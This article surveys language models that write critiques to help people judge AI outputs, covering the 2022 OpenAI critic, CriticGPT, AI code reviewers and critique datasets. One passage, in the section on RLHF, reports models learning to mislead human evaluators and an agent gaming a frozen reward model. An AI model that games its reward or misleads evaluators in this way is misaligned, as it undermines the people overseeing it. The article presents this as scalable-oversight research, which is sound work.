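# Language Models That Write Critiques to Help People Evaluate AI Outputs

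## What a critique model does and why evaluators need one

A critique model, or critic, is a language model that reads a question and an answer and writes, in ordinary language, what is wrong with the answer. The critique is meant for a person who has to judge the answer, which might be a summary, a piece of code or a proof. That person can check a specific complaint instead of searching for flaws unaided. Researchers at OpenAI published an early critic in 2022, and software companies now run critics over millions of code changes.

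*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) includes a small example with a question, an answer, a critique and a corrected answer. The task is to summarize the setting of a short story about a quiet king who does every job himself and takes the narrator adventuring. The story ends with the words "Thank you king Steve. Minecraft Steve." According to the answer, the story takes place in a medieval kingdom, the king is good and active, and the narrator is a child who wonders why he is so different from everyone else. None of this is obviously wrong, and a reader who skimmed the story would probably accept it. The critique is one sentence: "The answer should mention that the setting is a video game." The corrected summary places the medieval kingdom "in the video game Minecraft" and changes almost nothing else.

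This example illustrates the field's basic terms. The *base task* is the task whose outputs are being judged, here summarizing one aspect of a passage. Its input (the story plus the instruction) is the *question*, and its output (the summary) is the *answer*. The person who judges the answer is the *evaluator*, though papers also use labeler, rater, annotator, contractor and trainer. Rewriting an answer to improve it is *refinement*. It is conditional refinement if the rewriter works from a critique, as here, and direct refinement if the rewriter has only the question and the answer. *Critiqueability* is whether the answer contains any flaw, and *helpfulness* is whether a critique points out a real shortcoming. The Minecraft summary is labeled "Yes" for critiqueability, and its critique is labeled "Yes" for helpfulness.

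A *scoring model* takes the same question and answer and returns a number or a yes/no verdict, without reasons. The model that Saunders and colleagues trained can do this job as well. Given a prompt about whether the answer has a flaw, it assigns a probability to each of the two possible replies, and the score is

$$\frac{\Pr[\text{Yes}]}{\Pr[\text{Yes}]+\Pr[\text{No}]}$$

Suppose this came to 0.85 for the Minecraft summary (an invented figure). The evaluator would learn that something is probably wrong, but not whether the problem is with the kingdom, the king or the child. They would have to reread the story, having already missed the problem once. If they still found nothing, they would not know whether it was a false alarm or they had missed the flaw again. With the critique, they can look for signs of a video game and find one in the last line. This takes seconds if they have heard of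 Minecraft.

A critique does not show that the rest of the summary is sound, and the evaluator must still decide how much the omission matters. One person might think the video game is the whole point of the story, while another might call the complaint a *nitpick*, a real flaw too small to matter. Critics also report flaws that do not exist, known as *hallucinated flaws*. Saunders and colleagues make their critic write a critique even when the answer is perfect, and use the critiqueability score to decide whether anyone should ask for one. Critiques and scores can therefore work together, and a later section compares their measured results.

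### How human judgments train a language model

Evaluators matter because developers use their judgments to train the models. A language model first learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across a huge amount of text. This makes it fluent and gives it a lot of knowledge, but predicting text is different from answering a question well, so developers use human input to teach the model to do that.

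Demonstrations are the simplest input. People write good answers to sample questions, and supervised fine-tuning further trains the model to imitate them. The demonstrators' own skill limits what they can teach. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) gives the example of a simulated robot doing a backflip. A person may be unable to control the robot's joints but can still recognize a good backflip. People can therefore judge some behavior that they can't demonstrate, and judging is usually faster too.

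Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, is the standard way to train on judgments. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, set out a pipeline that they describe as similar to ChatGPT's. Leaving aside what is special to their own project, it has four steps:

1. The model writes several outputs for the same input.
2. People rate these outputs against each other.
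3. Developers fit a second model, the reward model, to the ratings. It reads an input and an output and returns a number, which should be high where people would have rated the output highly.
4. The first model writes many more outputs, the reward model scores each one, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts the first model toward whatever scored well.

The reward model saves labor, because reinforcement learning needs too many attempts for people to rate each one by hand. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) mentions agents that take weeks of real time to learn one Atari video game.

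The reward model learns what people approved of, and nothing in steps 3 and 4 checks whether an answer is correct. If raters skim, a summary that leaves out the video game gets the same rating as one that includes it, so training doesn't favor the better one. Training can also make answers worse. In step 4, the model tries many kinds of answers and moves toward the ones that score well, which can include well-written answers with errors that people regularly overlook. Over many rounds, the model can drift toward answers that look good but have flaws where people don't look, even if no one intends to deceive.

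Leike and colleagues reproduce an example from an Atari game, where the true score is available for comparison. Researchers froze a trained reward model and trained a new agent against it. The reward model's score for the agent kept rising while the agent's actual game score fell sharply.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) shows the same effect with human judges. RLHF raised human approval of the model's answers without a matching gain in correctness. On question answering, evaluators misjudged 42.9% of answers before RLHF and 58.5% after it, which is worse than random guessing. On programming tasks, the error rate rose from 31.3% to 45.7%. The rise on question answering was smaller, from 40.8% to 48.2%, when the reward model was general-purpose instead of specific to the task. Models trained against a better reward misled people far less often, so the problem seems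 to come from the reward rather than from reinforcement learning itself.

More careful raters would help, but only up to a point. OpenAI explains in *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) that ChatGPT's mistakes become more subtle as the model becomes more accurate, so the comparison in step 2 gets harder as the models improve. McAleese and colleagues ran their critic over ChatGPT training data that human raters had marked "flawless" and confirmed hundreds of errors in it. Critics are one method of *scalable oversight*, which means helping people supervise AI outputs that are too hard for them to judge unaided.

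### The bet: checking a flaw is easier than finding it

Critique models are worth building only if checking a flaw that someone has already pointed out takes less skill and effort than finding it. An artificial task from Saunders and colleagues shows the difference clearly. The question is a logical formula made of many short clauses, and the answer sets each variable to true or false. The answer is right only if it makes every clause true. An evaluator working alone checks the clauses one by one. In the paper's example, the critique names a single clause, "not *g*, or *f*, or *a*". The answer had set *g* to true and both *f* and *a* to false, so the clause is false and the answer is wrong. The evaluator can confirm this by looking up three values, however long the formula is.

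RLHF already relies on a related assumption, that judging an answer is easier than producing one. Leike and colleagues state this assumption but note that judging the answer to a yes/no question can be as hard as working it out, unless the answer comes with an explanation. The assumption behind critique models applies when judging the whole answer has itself become too hard.

Irving and colleagues make the relation between the two levels precise with an analogy from complexity theory, the study of how hard problems are for computers. Replace the human judge with a fast program $H$ that returns true or false, and let $q$ be the question. Ordinary training on judgments corresponds to

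$$\exists x.\; H(q,x)$$

meaning "find an answer $x$ that the judge accepts". Now let an opponent raise an objection $y$ before the judge decides:

$$\exists x\,\forall y.\; H(q,x,y)$$

The answer has to survive every possible objection $y$, which the critic's job is to supply. The first formula covers NP, the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check. The second covers a class one step higher, which theorists generally believe to be larger. So in theory the same limited judge can settle harder questions with a critic's help. Irving and colleagues present this only as an analogy, and they assume players far stronger than any real model.

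Unlike $H$, real evaluators can believe a false objection. Irving and colleagues foresaw that a claimed flaw might itself be flawed, and that someone would then have to point this out. Their proposal rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and they say that only experiments can settle whether this holds in a given setting. When a mistake is spread across many parts of an answer, a short critique may also be no easier to check than the answer itself. OpenAI's 2024 post lists such mistakes among those its critic does not address. Later sections cover tests of the claim with real evaluators.

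### From the 2018 proposals to critics in daily use

Three papers in 2018 developed the idea of using AI to help people evaluate AI. Irving and colleagues proposed debate, in which two AI systems argue in front of a human judge. In their example, the systems debate where the judge should go on vacation. One says Alaska and the other says Bali. The first objects that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The passport objection is in effect a critique. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, proposed building up a training signal for hard problems by combining solutions to easier ones. Leike and colleagues, most of them at the AI laboratory DeepMind, proposed recursive reward modeling, in which people train a simple assistant and then use it to help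 judge the next, more capable system. To train an AI novelist, for example, an evaluator would use assistants that summarize the plot and check the spelling. Language models were then too weak to test these ideas in open conversation. The debate paper's experiment used images of handwritten digits, with a small image classifier as the judge.

Saunders and colleagues applied the idea to real text in 2022. They trained models on critiques written by people, and evaluators who saw the models' critiques found about 50% more flaws in summaries than evaluators working alone. OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) acknowledges that people need only about ten minutes to evaluate a summary, so the experiment could not show what happens when the task is too hard for the evaluator.

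In 2024, OpenAI moved on to code with CriticGPT, a critic that McAleese and colleagues built from GPT-4 and trained with RLHF. In one example, a programmer wants a function that opens files only inside the directory "/safedir", and ChatGPT's code tests whether the file's full path starts with those characters. CriticGPT wrote that the test is insecure because a link to another location or a directory with a similar name would pass it. An evaluator who would not have thought of this can immediately confirm the problem with similar names, because "/safedir_old/passwords" also starts with "/safedir". When OpenAI had trainers compare two critiques of the same code, they preferred the one from a person working with CriticGPT over the one from a person working alone more than 60% of the time.

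Code review has since become the main everyday use of critique models. CriticGPT itself was not suitable for deployment, according to *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025), but it shaped the methods behind OpenAI's later reviewer, which can read the whole code base and run the code. By October 2025 that reviewer was handling more than 100,000 outside pull requests (proposed code changes) a day, and authors changed their code after 52.7% of its comments. GitHub's rival reviewer, Copilot, has completed more than 60 million reviews, according to GitHub's *60 million Copilot code reviews and counting*. A newer version sends the same change to several AI reviewers and merges their findings. GitHub tested two tiers of this version on 1.4 million pull requests, and 75% of the better tier's comments pointed to real issues, according to Help Net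 Security's *GitHub Copilot brings multiple AI reviewers to the same code change* (2026). OpenAI and GitHub reported these figures about their own products.

A shortage of review capacity helps explain the demand for critique models. Kerner (2026), in *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*, reports a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders, sponsored by a company that sells AI code review. In it, 45% named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software, and 47% said their organizations rely on AI agents to review code those agents wrote. It is less clear whether critics can replace human reviewers. In the pull requests studied in *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (2026), developers merged 45.20% of those that only AI tools had reviewed, compared with 68.37% of those that only people had reviewed. The gap probably overstates the tools' weakness,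 because reviewers were not assigned at random and the changes that no person reviews may be worse to begin with.

Mathematics is the other area where critics are already in use. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) describes a model that writes proofs and looks for problems in them, with an additional check to remove hallucinated flaws. Its critiques are mainly for the model itself, which learns to fix the problems before it finishes a proof. Google's Paper Assistant Tool writes critiques for people. It offered authors feedback on their papers before they submitted them to STOC 2026, a leading conference in theoretical computer science. *Gemini-backed Paper Assistant Tool provides automated feedback for theoretical computer scientists* (Cohen-Addad and Woodruff, 2025) reports that authors accepted the offer for more than 80% of submissions. One author wrote that the tool had found an "embarrassingly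 simple bug that evaded us for months" and that made the whole proof incorrect. Authors also had to discard hallucinated flaws, often where the tool had trouble with notation or figures, and Cohen-Addad and Woodruff say they succeeded because they were experts in the subject.

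## Choosing the form of a critique

An evaluator still has to check each critique, and the critique's form affects how long that takes. Before collecting training data, a designer has to decide whether a critique covers one flaw or all of them, whether it points to a place in the answer, whether it offers a correction, and whether the critic may report that it found nothing wrong.

Saunders and colleagues designed their 2022 critic to write free-text critiques that each describe one flaw. They told the labelers who wrote the example critiques to keep each one fairly "atomic", so that it didn't combine unrelated problems. They also asked labelers to be as specific as possible and to avoid critiques like "This answer could be better". A labeler with four complaints about a summary wrote four critiques, roughly in order of importance.

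The main advantage of an atomic critique is that an evaluator can accept or reject it whole, so one yes-or-no judgment is usually enough. McAleese and colleagues gave this up with CriticGPT, whose critiques usually contain several comments. They describe two critiques of the same program. One correctly describes a serious bug but also makes a false claim, and the other raises two minor quibbles and gets nothing wrong. It is hard to say which is better, so they had contractors rate each critique on several questions, such as whether it found a known bug and whether it contained a nitpick or an invented problem.

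### Repeated and vague critiques

A model that writes critiques one at a time repeats itself, because it writes each one without seeing the others. Saunders and colleagues published ten randomly chosen answers, sampled eight critiques of each from their largest model, and removed duplicates. They printed the model's helpfulness score (its estimated probability that the critique is helpful) and a labeler's verdict beside each critique.

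One answer summarizes why Mike Pompeo, then US Secretary of State, wanted a more limited view of human rights. It calls property rights and religious freedom "foremost principals". Removing duplicates from eight attempts left five critiques, all about the word "principals". Three, two of which differ only by a full stop, rightly correct it to "principles" and score 0.730, 0.704 and 0.584. The other two wrongly suggest adding an "l" (0.127) and an "a" (0.151), and the labeler rejected both. The scores separate the good advice from the bad very well here. But the eight attempts produced a single spelling correction, and an evaluator would still not know whether the summary gets Pompeo's reasons right.

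Saunders and colleagues also tried training the model to write a set of critiques at once, which might have reduced the repetition, but they went back to single critiques to keep the setup simple. A later section covers how many critiques an evaluator should see.

Another of the ten answers lists measures against the coronavirus in Los Angeles. It ends with a sentence about a rise in hate crimes against Asians, which is not a measure against the virus. These are the eight critiques, with one shortened:

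| Critique | Helpfulness score | Labeler's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The last sentence is irrelevant. | 0.89 | Helpful |
| The article doesn't claim that the Navy ship moves people away from hotspots. | 0.78 | Helpful |
| The response includes extraneous information not useful for the task. | 0.65 | Helpful |
| The response contains a lot of unnecessary information. | 0.51 | Helpful |
| The Navy ship Mercy is irrelevant to the question. | 0.51 | Not helpful |
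| The response mentions facts extraneous to the question being asked. | 0.39 | Helpful |
| This is inaccurate and should be omitted. | 0.26 | Not helpful |
| Rephrase the first sentence to show what the city is working towards. | 0.16 | Helpful |

An evaluator can quickly confirm the top critique. Three others make the same kind of complaint without saying which part of the answer is irrelevant. The labeler reasonably accepted all three because the complaint is true, but the evaluator would still have to find the irrelevant sentence. Specific critiques are also easier to reject. A reader can decide that the Navy ship does belong in the answer, but "a lot of unnecessary information" is too vague to refute.

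The critique about "extraneous information" appears word for word in the samples for two other answers, one about the history of a church and one about a man found dead at a golf course. Readers learn little about an answer from a complaint that fits three unrelated ones. For the golf course answer, the model gave the critique a helpfulness score of only 0.16, but a labeler working with the model's help adopted it.

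### Severity and category

Labelers also graded how serious each flaw was. The grades were Minor, Medium, Major and Critical, and Saunders and colleagues intended each to be about twice as severe as the one before. Taken literally, one Critical flaw weighs as much as eight Minor ones. For topic-based summaries, labelers also chose a category:

- *Coverage*: the summary leaves out relevant information from the passage.
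- *Accuracy*: the summary gives incorrect information.
- *Coherence*: the summary is poorly written, confusing or nonsensical.
- *Other*: anything else.

The Minecraft critique would fall under Coverage. This scheme has no obvious category for irrelevant material, and the labeler in the golf course case also filed that complaint under Coverage, although the problem was too much information.

The grades depend on who gives them. In one sample, a deliberately misleading summary says that soldiers came to take a girl's mother, when they came for her father. One labeler graded this error Major and another graded it Critical. The second labeler also rated the summary 7 out of 7, presumably by mistake.

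Even a rough grade of severity adds information that the helpfulness score leaves out. The score estimates whether a person would accept the complaint, and people readily accept small ones. The highest score in the ten samples, 0.948, went to two critiques saying that a short biography should name its subject's children. The critique that corrected the mother to the father scored 0.74. Saunders and colleagues suspected that their helpfulness model favored nitpicks over severe flaws. They suggested training a model to predict severity but had not done so.

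### Comments attached to quotes

CriticGPT quotes a piece of the code and writes a comment about it. In the file-path example, its comment appears directly below the line that checks the path with Python's `startswith()` function, so the evaluator can see which check it is about. The critique "This is inaccurate and should be omitted" in the coronavirus list is useless because nobody can tell what "this" refers to. It could have been a good critique if it had appeared below a quotation.

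Quoting works less well when the problem is something missing, because the answer contains nothing to quote. When Saunders and colleagues collected highlights, they required labelers to highlight text in the passage for Coverage critiques and in the answer for Accuracy and Coherence critiques. In code, the critic can usually choose the nearest line. In one example from McAleese and colleagues, a program encrypts a message but discards the tag that would reveal tampering, and CriticGPT attached its critique to the line that discards the tag. Bugs spread over many lines are harder to place, and McAleese and colleagues did not investigate them. Critics of mathematical solutions can refer to numbered steps instead, as a later section describes.

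The measured benefit of quotes is small. Saunders and colleagues retrained their model to supply supporting quotes, which the interface highlighted when a labeler clicked on a critique. Labelers found no more flaws with the quotes, but they saved a little under a minute per answer, on a task that took about six minutes in another of the project's trials. A simple program that highlighted the longest string shared by the critique and the text saved almost as much time, so the model's choice of quotes added little. Quotes may save more time on long programs, but McAleese and colleagues did not compare quoted comments with free text.

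Separate comments let an evaluator keep some and delete others, and contractors working with CriticGPT commonly did both. Evaluators have to sort the comments themselves because all of them look equally important. On the file-path program, CriticGPT also criticized the code for opening files only for reading and for printing error details. McAleese and colleagues acknowledge that it overstated these issues. The critique ended with a remark, not attached to any line, that "these issues must be addressed". A severity grade might have helped, if the critic had graded honestly.

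### Diagnosis or correction

The `startswith()` comment also includes a suggested fix, `os.path.commonpath`, which compares whole directory names, so "/safedir_old" would no longer pass as "/safedir". It does not follow links, though, so a link inside "/safedir" that leads elsewhere would still get through unless the program resolved links first. The function therefore solves only one of the two problems CriticGPT pointed out. An evaluator who only has to judge the code can ignore the suggestion, but a programmer who wants to use it also has to check whether it works.

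In summaries, a correction often makes the complaint checkable. For the biography, one critique said only that the answer "contains inaccurate information", and the labeler rejected it. Another listed the four missing children, so a reader could look for the names in the passage and add them to the summary.

Many of the 2022 critiques lack such corrections. In *Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight*, Cen, Li and colleagues (2026) sorted them with ChatGPT and manually checked a sample. They classed 47% of the 1,728 summarization critiques and 49% of the 1,851 question-answering critiques as non-constructive, meaning they gave no fix. They attribute this to the labelers not having to use their critiques to correct anything. This explanation is incomplete, because Saunders and colleagues had labelers write a refinement for each critique during much of the data collection.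 However, those labelers wrote the refinements themselves with the passage in front of them, so the critique did not need to contain the correction.

Cen and colleagues use critiques to improve detailed descriptions of short videos. A model drafts a caption, a trained person critiques it, and the model rewrites the caption from that critique. If the new caption is still wrong, the person revises the critique and the model tries again. Each critique covers the whole caption and often contains several numbered corrections. For a clip of an aircraft, the critic pointed out, among other things, that the plane flies from right to left and that the cloud behind it was already there. People write the critiques and a model uses them, which is the reverse of CriticGPT.

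### Damaging one property at a time

This project also produced a controlled test of what makes a critique good. Cen and colleagues started with the human-written critiques and had language models damage them in one of three ways:

- *Accuracy*: add a false or irrelevant detail, or replace a correct detail with a plausible wrong one.
- *Completeness*: remove one needed correction.
- *Constructiveness*: keep the complaint but remove the fix, so that "the man is wearing black, not white" becomes "the man is not wearing white".

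They then fine-tuned Qwen3-VL, an open video-language model, on each version and tested it on three tasks: writing captions, telling a corrected caption from the faulty draft, and writing critiques. They scored the captions and critiques by BLEU-4, which measures how many short word sequences a text shares with a human-approved reference. On the comparison task, guessing gives 50%.

| Critiques used in training | Captions (BLEU-4) | Picking the better caption | Critiques (BLEU-4) |
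|---|---|---|---|
| Human, checked by a reviewer | 18.2 | 89.8% | 41.7 |
| Human, before the review | 14.8 | 73.1% | 35.7 |
| Fixes removed | 13.4 | 67.2% | 32.9 |
| One correction removed | 12.5 | 56.6% | 28.7 |
| False detail added or swapped in | 12.1 | 47.1% | 21.9 |
| Written by Gemini-2.5-Pro with the video | 12.7 | 62.0% | 26.2 |
| Written by Gemini-2.5-Pro without the video | 10.9 | 44.5% | 21.1 |

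False details did the most harm. With them, the model did slightly worse than guessing at picking the better caption, and its own captions were about as good as after training on captions without critiques or preference labels (12.0). Critiques with false details were only slightly better than those Gemini-2.5-Pro invented without seeing the video. Removing the fixes did the least harm, but it still lowered the score on the comparison task by more than 20 percentage points. The review stage also made a large difference, even though the critics were trained specialists and nobody had deliberately made their critiques worse.

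Each of the three losses hurt, but their order is less certain. The edits differed in size, since one version changed a single detail while another removed every fix. The versions also overlap, because some of the "incomplete" and "non-constructive" critiques were also false. When a critique contained only one correction, or consisted only of suggestions, removing that content would have left nothing, so the instructions replaced the whole critique with a statement that the caption was accurate. The critique scores have a further problem, because a model trained on critiques without fixes will share fewer words with references that include them.

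The study measured how well a model learns from critiques but did not test whether the same properties help a person judge an answer. A false detail might mislead people less if they check each point against the video, or more if they trust the critic. A missing fix probably matters less to people, since they can reject a caption without knowing how to correct it.

### When the answer has no flaw

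A critic also needs a suitable response when the answer is good. Saunders and colleagues' critic has to write a critique even then. They put the label "Yes" for critiqueability before every critique in their training data, so the model saw critiques only of answers that supposedly had a flaw. One of the ten samples shows the result. The answer correctly responds to the question by listing three ways to accompany Bach's motets, in one clear sentence. The model suggested that the answer "could be phrased as a complete sentence", which it already was, that its pronouns could be clearer, although it has none, and that it should define "a cappella". The labeler rejected all three critiques.

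These complaints would do little harm if the designer used the scores. The pronoun complaint had a helpfulness score of 0.030, and the answer's critiqueability score was only 0.178, so a designer could have chosen not to ask for critiques. The threshold is hard to set, though, because another sample answer scored only 0.248 for critiqueability and the labeler still accepted two of its eight critiques.

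Cen and colleagues instead let the critic approve an answer. When a caption is already correct, they train the model to reply with a fixed sentence saying that it needs no edits. CriticGPT, at least in its basic version, could also report no problems. When McAleese and colleagues used it to check the "flawless" training data, they sent people only the cases where it had identified a problem.

Letting the critic approve an answer spares evaluators from invented complaints, but the critic may then approve a flawed answer. This mistake is harder to catch than a false complaint, because the evaluator can't just check a specific complaint against the answer and has to review the whole answer, which is the work the critic was meant to save.

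## Training a critic on human-written critiques

The simplest way to build a critic is to pay people to write critiques, then train a language model to imitate them. Saunders and colleagues built their 2022 critic this way, and OpenAI presented the result as a proof of concept.

In supervised fine-tuning, each training text contains a passage, a question, an answer and a critique written by a human labeler. Training adjusts the model so that each token of the critique becomes slightly more probable given the text before it. After thousands of such texts, the model tends to respond to a new passage, question and answer with the kind of criticism the labelers would make.

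### Three rounds of collection

A critic has to learn from flawed answers, preferably ones with the flaws that models produce. Saunders and colleagues therefore alternated between collecting data and training models.

In the first round, labelers read a short story, Wikipedia article or web page and wrote one to eight questions about it, with answers. This produced over 6,000 questions on over 2,000 passages. They had to choose topics that a reader could not summarize just by searching for a keyword. They usually included a topic that the passage didn't cover, for which the right answer was empty. Saunders and colleagues then trained a model on these answers alone.

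In the second round, labelers saw several of this model's answers to each question. They rated each answer from 1 to 7, ranked the answers, and wrote critiques, often with refinements that each built on the one before.

In the third round, a model trained on the data so far wrote between 8 and 16 critiques of each answer, and labelers marked each critique as helpful or not. If none was helpful, they said whether a helpful critique existed. If some were helpful, they said whether they had a substantively different and better one. In both cases they could write that critique down, so this round also collected human critiques of flaws the model had missed.

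The table lists the tasks and the number of training examples for topic-based summarization. Q is the question (including the passage), A is an answer and C is a critique.

| Task | Inputs → output | Training examples |
|---|---|---|
| Answering (the base task) | Q → A | 6,235 |
| Critiqueability | Q, A → yes/no | 31,279 |
| Critique | Q, A → C | 15,277 |
| Helpfulness | Q, A, C → yes/no | 41,724 |
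| Refinement | Q, A, C → A | 14,323 |

During training, Saunders and colleagues removed the critique from half of the refinement examples, which turned them into examples of direct refinement, where the model improves an answer without seeing a critique. They also kept 19,194 critiques from an earlier phase, when labelers worked on question answering and general summaries. In all, the critic learned from about 34,500 human critiques.

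Helpfulness judgments are the most numerous, probably because judging a critique takes much less work than writing one. The critiqueability labels were a by-product of the second round. Saunders and colleagues assumed that an answer was flawless if the labeler wrote no critique of it, and that the last refinement in a series was flawless too. If a labeler wrote three critiques and three refinements, the original answer and the first two refinements each got a "Yes" and the third got a "No".

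This method saves labor, but whenever a labeler missed a flaw, the model was trained as if the answer had none. The project's later experiment with critic-assisted labelers suggests that unaided labelers missed quite a few flaws.

### One model for every task

Saunders and colleagues shuffled all these examples and trained a single model on them, so the same model writes the answers and the critiques. They did this because a critic can't report what it hasn't learned. Suppose the model that summarized the quiet king's story had learned who Minecraft Steve is, but a separately trained critic had not. The critic could not point out that the story is set in a video game. With joint training, Saunders and colleagues expected the critic to know about any mistake that the answering model "knows about".

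But the critic also lacks whatever knowledge the answering model lacks. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma et al., 2026), a survey of language feedback, reports that models get worse at correcting themselves when the critique comes from a source with the same blind spots as the source of the answer. It also cites work in which a separately trained critic improved reasoning. Joint training ensures that the critic knows at least as much as the answering model, but it cannot supply a fact that both lack. It is therefore better suited to getting a model to reveal flaws it can already recognize than to catching errors that come from missing knowledge.

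Sharing one model also makes it important to control which words the model learns to produce. Training minimizes a loss, a number that is high when the model finds the training text surprising. Saunders and colleagues masked out everything except the human-written part, so that only those tokens counted. This can be written as

$$L=-\sum_t m_t\,\log p(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

where $x_t$ is the token at position $t$, and $m_t$ is 1 if the labeler wrote that token and 0 otherwise. The model still reads the masked text, because each prediction depends on everything before it, but it gets no credit for predicting the passage, the question or the answer.

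The answer in a critique example usually comes from a model and contains a flaw. Without the loss mask, the example would train the model to write the flawed answer as well as the critique, which is a problem because the same model also has to answer questions. The passages were also far longer than the critiques. If a passage has 1,500 tokens and the critique has 20, an unmasked loss would mostly train the model to reproduce the passage.

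### Turning a yes or no into a score

The yes/no tasks use the same method. In the training format, the line "Are there any critiques for the above answer? If so, write one" follows the answer, and the next token is "Yes" or "No". The critiqueability score is the trained model's probability of "Yes" at that point, divided by its combined probability of "Yes" and "No".

In one sample, the question was what a passage says about domestic violence statistics, and the model replied "No answer", meaning that the passage didn't cover the topic. Suppose it then gave "Yes" a probability of 0.884 and "No" a probability of 0.076, with the remaining 0.040 spread over other tokens (these three figures are invented). The critiqueability score would be

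$$\frac{0.884}{0.884+0.076}=0.921$$

which is the score the model actually gave this answer, the highest of the ten published samples. The labeler accepted seven of the eight critiques the model wrote about it. Dividing by the sum removes the probability that went to irrelevant tokens.

The score gives more information than the word "Yes" alone. The summary of Mike Pompeo's views on human rights scored 0.510, so "Yes" was only slightly more likely than the other reply. The helpfulness score works the same way, with the critique added to the input.

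Both scores predict what a labeler would say, and labelers disagree. When two of them compared the same critiques, they agreed only about 75% of the time. A score of 0.7 can therefore mean that the model is unsure or that labelers would disagree.

### How the trained critic compared

Saunders and colleagues compared their best critic with human critiques and with InstructGPT, a type of OpenAI model trained with RLHF to follow instructions. They built the InstructGPT baseline from the same pre-trained model but did not train it to critique. They prompted one version with instructions and another with a few examples. Labelers judged how often each source's critiques were helpful. They also marked which critiques were unambiguously helpful, to check that the trained critic's ratings did not come only from nitpicks.

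The trained critic's critiques were helpful more often than those of the prompted models, but clearly less often than human-written ones. Saunders and colleagues were surprised by how well the prompted models did without training on the task.

Two features of the test may have affected the gaps. The test included only answers in which a person had already found something to criticize, so human critics could not fail by finding nothing. This may have made them look better than they would on a random sample. The trained critic may also have had an advantage over InstructGPT because it had learned to write the kind of complaint the project's labelers write, and those labelers may prefer critiques that resemble their own.

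### The ceiling of imitation

Saunders and colleagues acknowledge that a critic trained only by imitation is unlikely to write a critique that no labeler would have written. The training loss rewards the critic for matching what labelers write, in roughly the same proportions. If labelers often suggest adding a name and seldom notice a reversed fact, the critic will do the same. The loss also weights every human-written token equally, so a trivial complaint counts as much as a serious one of the same length.

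A critic trained on human-written critiques could still outperform any one labeler. Because it learned from many people and can be sampled several times, it may raise a point that the evaluator would have missed but a colleague would have caught. Its performance also doesn't decline with fatigue. Saunders and colleagues describe their critic as a way to make their own labelers more careful.

The limit matters more when nobody in the group knows the relevant fact. Saunders and colleagues imagine a common security hole in code that nobody has discovered yet. No labeler would write a critique about it, so the model could not learn to report it by imitation. But a programmer who read a critique describing the hole might be able to confirm it. People can recognize more good critiques than they can write, so the third round's judgments contain information that the written critiques lack. The 2022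 project used those judgments to rank the critic's output. It did not use reinforcement learning, which is needed to train the critic to write critiques that people would judge helpful.

### Where later critiques came from

Saunders and colleagues released their critiques, refinements and judgments, and Cen and colleagues were still analyzing this data in 2026. Researchers who wanted a critic for other kinds of answers needed new data, and critiques are expensive to write.

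For *Shepherd*, Wang, Yu and colleagues at Meta (2023) collected critiques that people had already written on Stack Exchange and in 16 question-and-answer communities on Reddit. They treated each post as a question, each direct comment as an answer and each reply to a comment as a critique. Many replies are jokes or further questions, so the researchers kept only those that contained phrases such as "incorrect" or "you're right", or that came before the author edited the answer. As a rough check on quality, they also required a reply that called an answer wrong to have more votes than the answer.

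Some of the remaining critiques are still rude. One begins "You are obviously wrong" and ends by asking someone to kill Internet Explorer. Wang and colleagues therefore added 1,317 examples from expert annotators, who saw a correct answer next to the faulty one to help them spot errors. The supplier quoted $8 per example, or about $10,500 for the 1,317 left after cleaning.

Shepherd is a model with 7 billion parameters, trained on about 8,000 examples in all. Human raters preferred its critiques to ChatGPT's 49.6% of the time, which is a tie, and to SelFee's 59.7% of the time. SelFee is the same size but was trained on 178,000 examples generated with ChatGPT. Adding more critiques written by experts to the training data improved Shepherd, although GPT-4 judged that comparison instead of human raters.

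Shepherd earned the top rating more often than ChatGPT, but it also misjudged more answers. When an answer stated that some species of frogs eat nectar, Shepherd called it inaccurate and wrote that frogs don't typically eat nectar, except for a few species, which is nearly the same claim.

Wang, Zeng and colleagues at NVIDIA (2025) collected human feedback on a much larger scale for *HelpSteer3*. They paid over 7,000 annotators in more than 80 countries to write feedback on 81,642 responses, and banned them from using language models. For each response, three to five people each wrote an assessment of 2 to 10 sentences, and the team kept the three that agreed most. Separate annotators used the feedback to edit 14,461 responses.

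Annotators first had to say how helpful the response was, from "not helpful" to "perfectly helpful", whereas the 2022 labelers only had to point out flaws. The model trained on this feedback often described a response's quality without criticizing anything, probably in part because it was imitating overall assessments that included praise. Only about two in ten samples contained a usable suggestion, so the team generated more feedback and ranked it by its use of words such as "lack", "improve" and "but".

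The advantage of a trained critic over a prompted one was also less clear in this project than in 2022. The team had a strong general model revise its own answers to Arena Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests. The model scored 85.4 with the trained critic's feedback, 84.6 with its own feedback, and 85.0 without revision. Each score had a margin of error of about 1.5 points, so these results are indistinguishable. When a trained editing model made the revisions using the trained critic's feedback, the score rose to 87.0. The team did not test that editor with the general model's own feedback, which was several times longer than the feedback the editor had learned from.

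The editing model also shows a weakness of supervised fine-tuning. Before the team added reinforcement learning, the model returned about 30% of the answers unchanged, even when the feedback listed clear improvements. The team suspected that it had learned to copy because human editors leave most of an answer as it is, so a model that repeats every token gets most of them right.

In several 2026 projects, people check or supplement text that models write. For *MuseCritic* (2026), a critic of songs, Gemini-3-Pro wrote the critiques, and two music experts listened to each song and reviewed its critique. If either expert rejected a critique, Gemini revised it and both reviewed it again. The 2,199 accepted critiques became the training data. This method may raise the imitation ceiling, because the critiques can include points that the experts would recognize but not think of themselves. However,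 the critic is learning from Gemini, so it may also miss what Gemini tends to overlook.

*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) uses a model to consolidate human critiques of creative writing. Three annotators independently assessed each pair of texts, then Gemini-3-Flash merged their comments, removed vague ones and resolved conflicts. The merged critiques are tidier than the raw comments, but they may hide real differences in taste.

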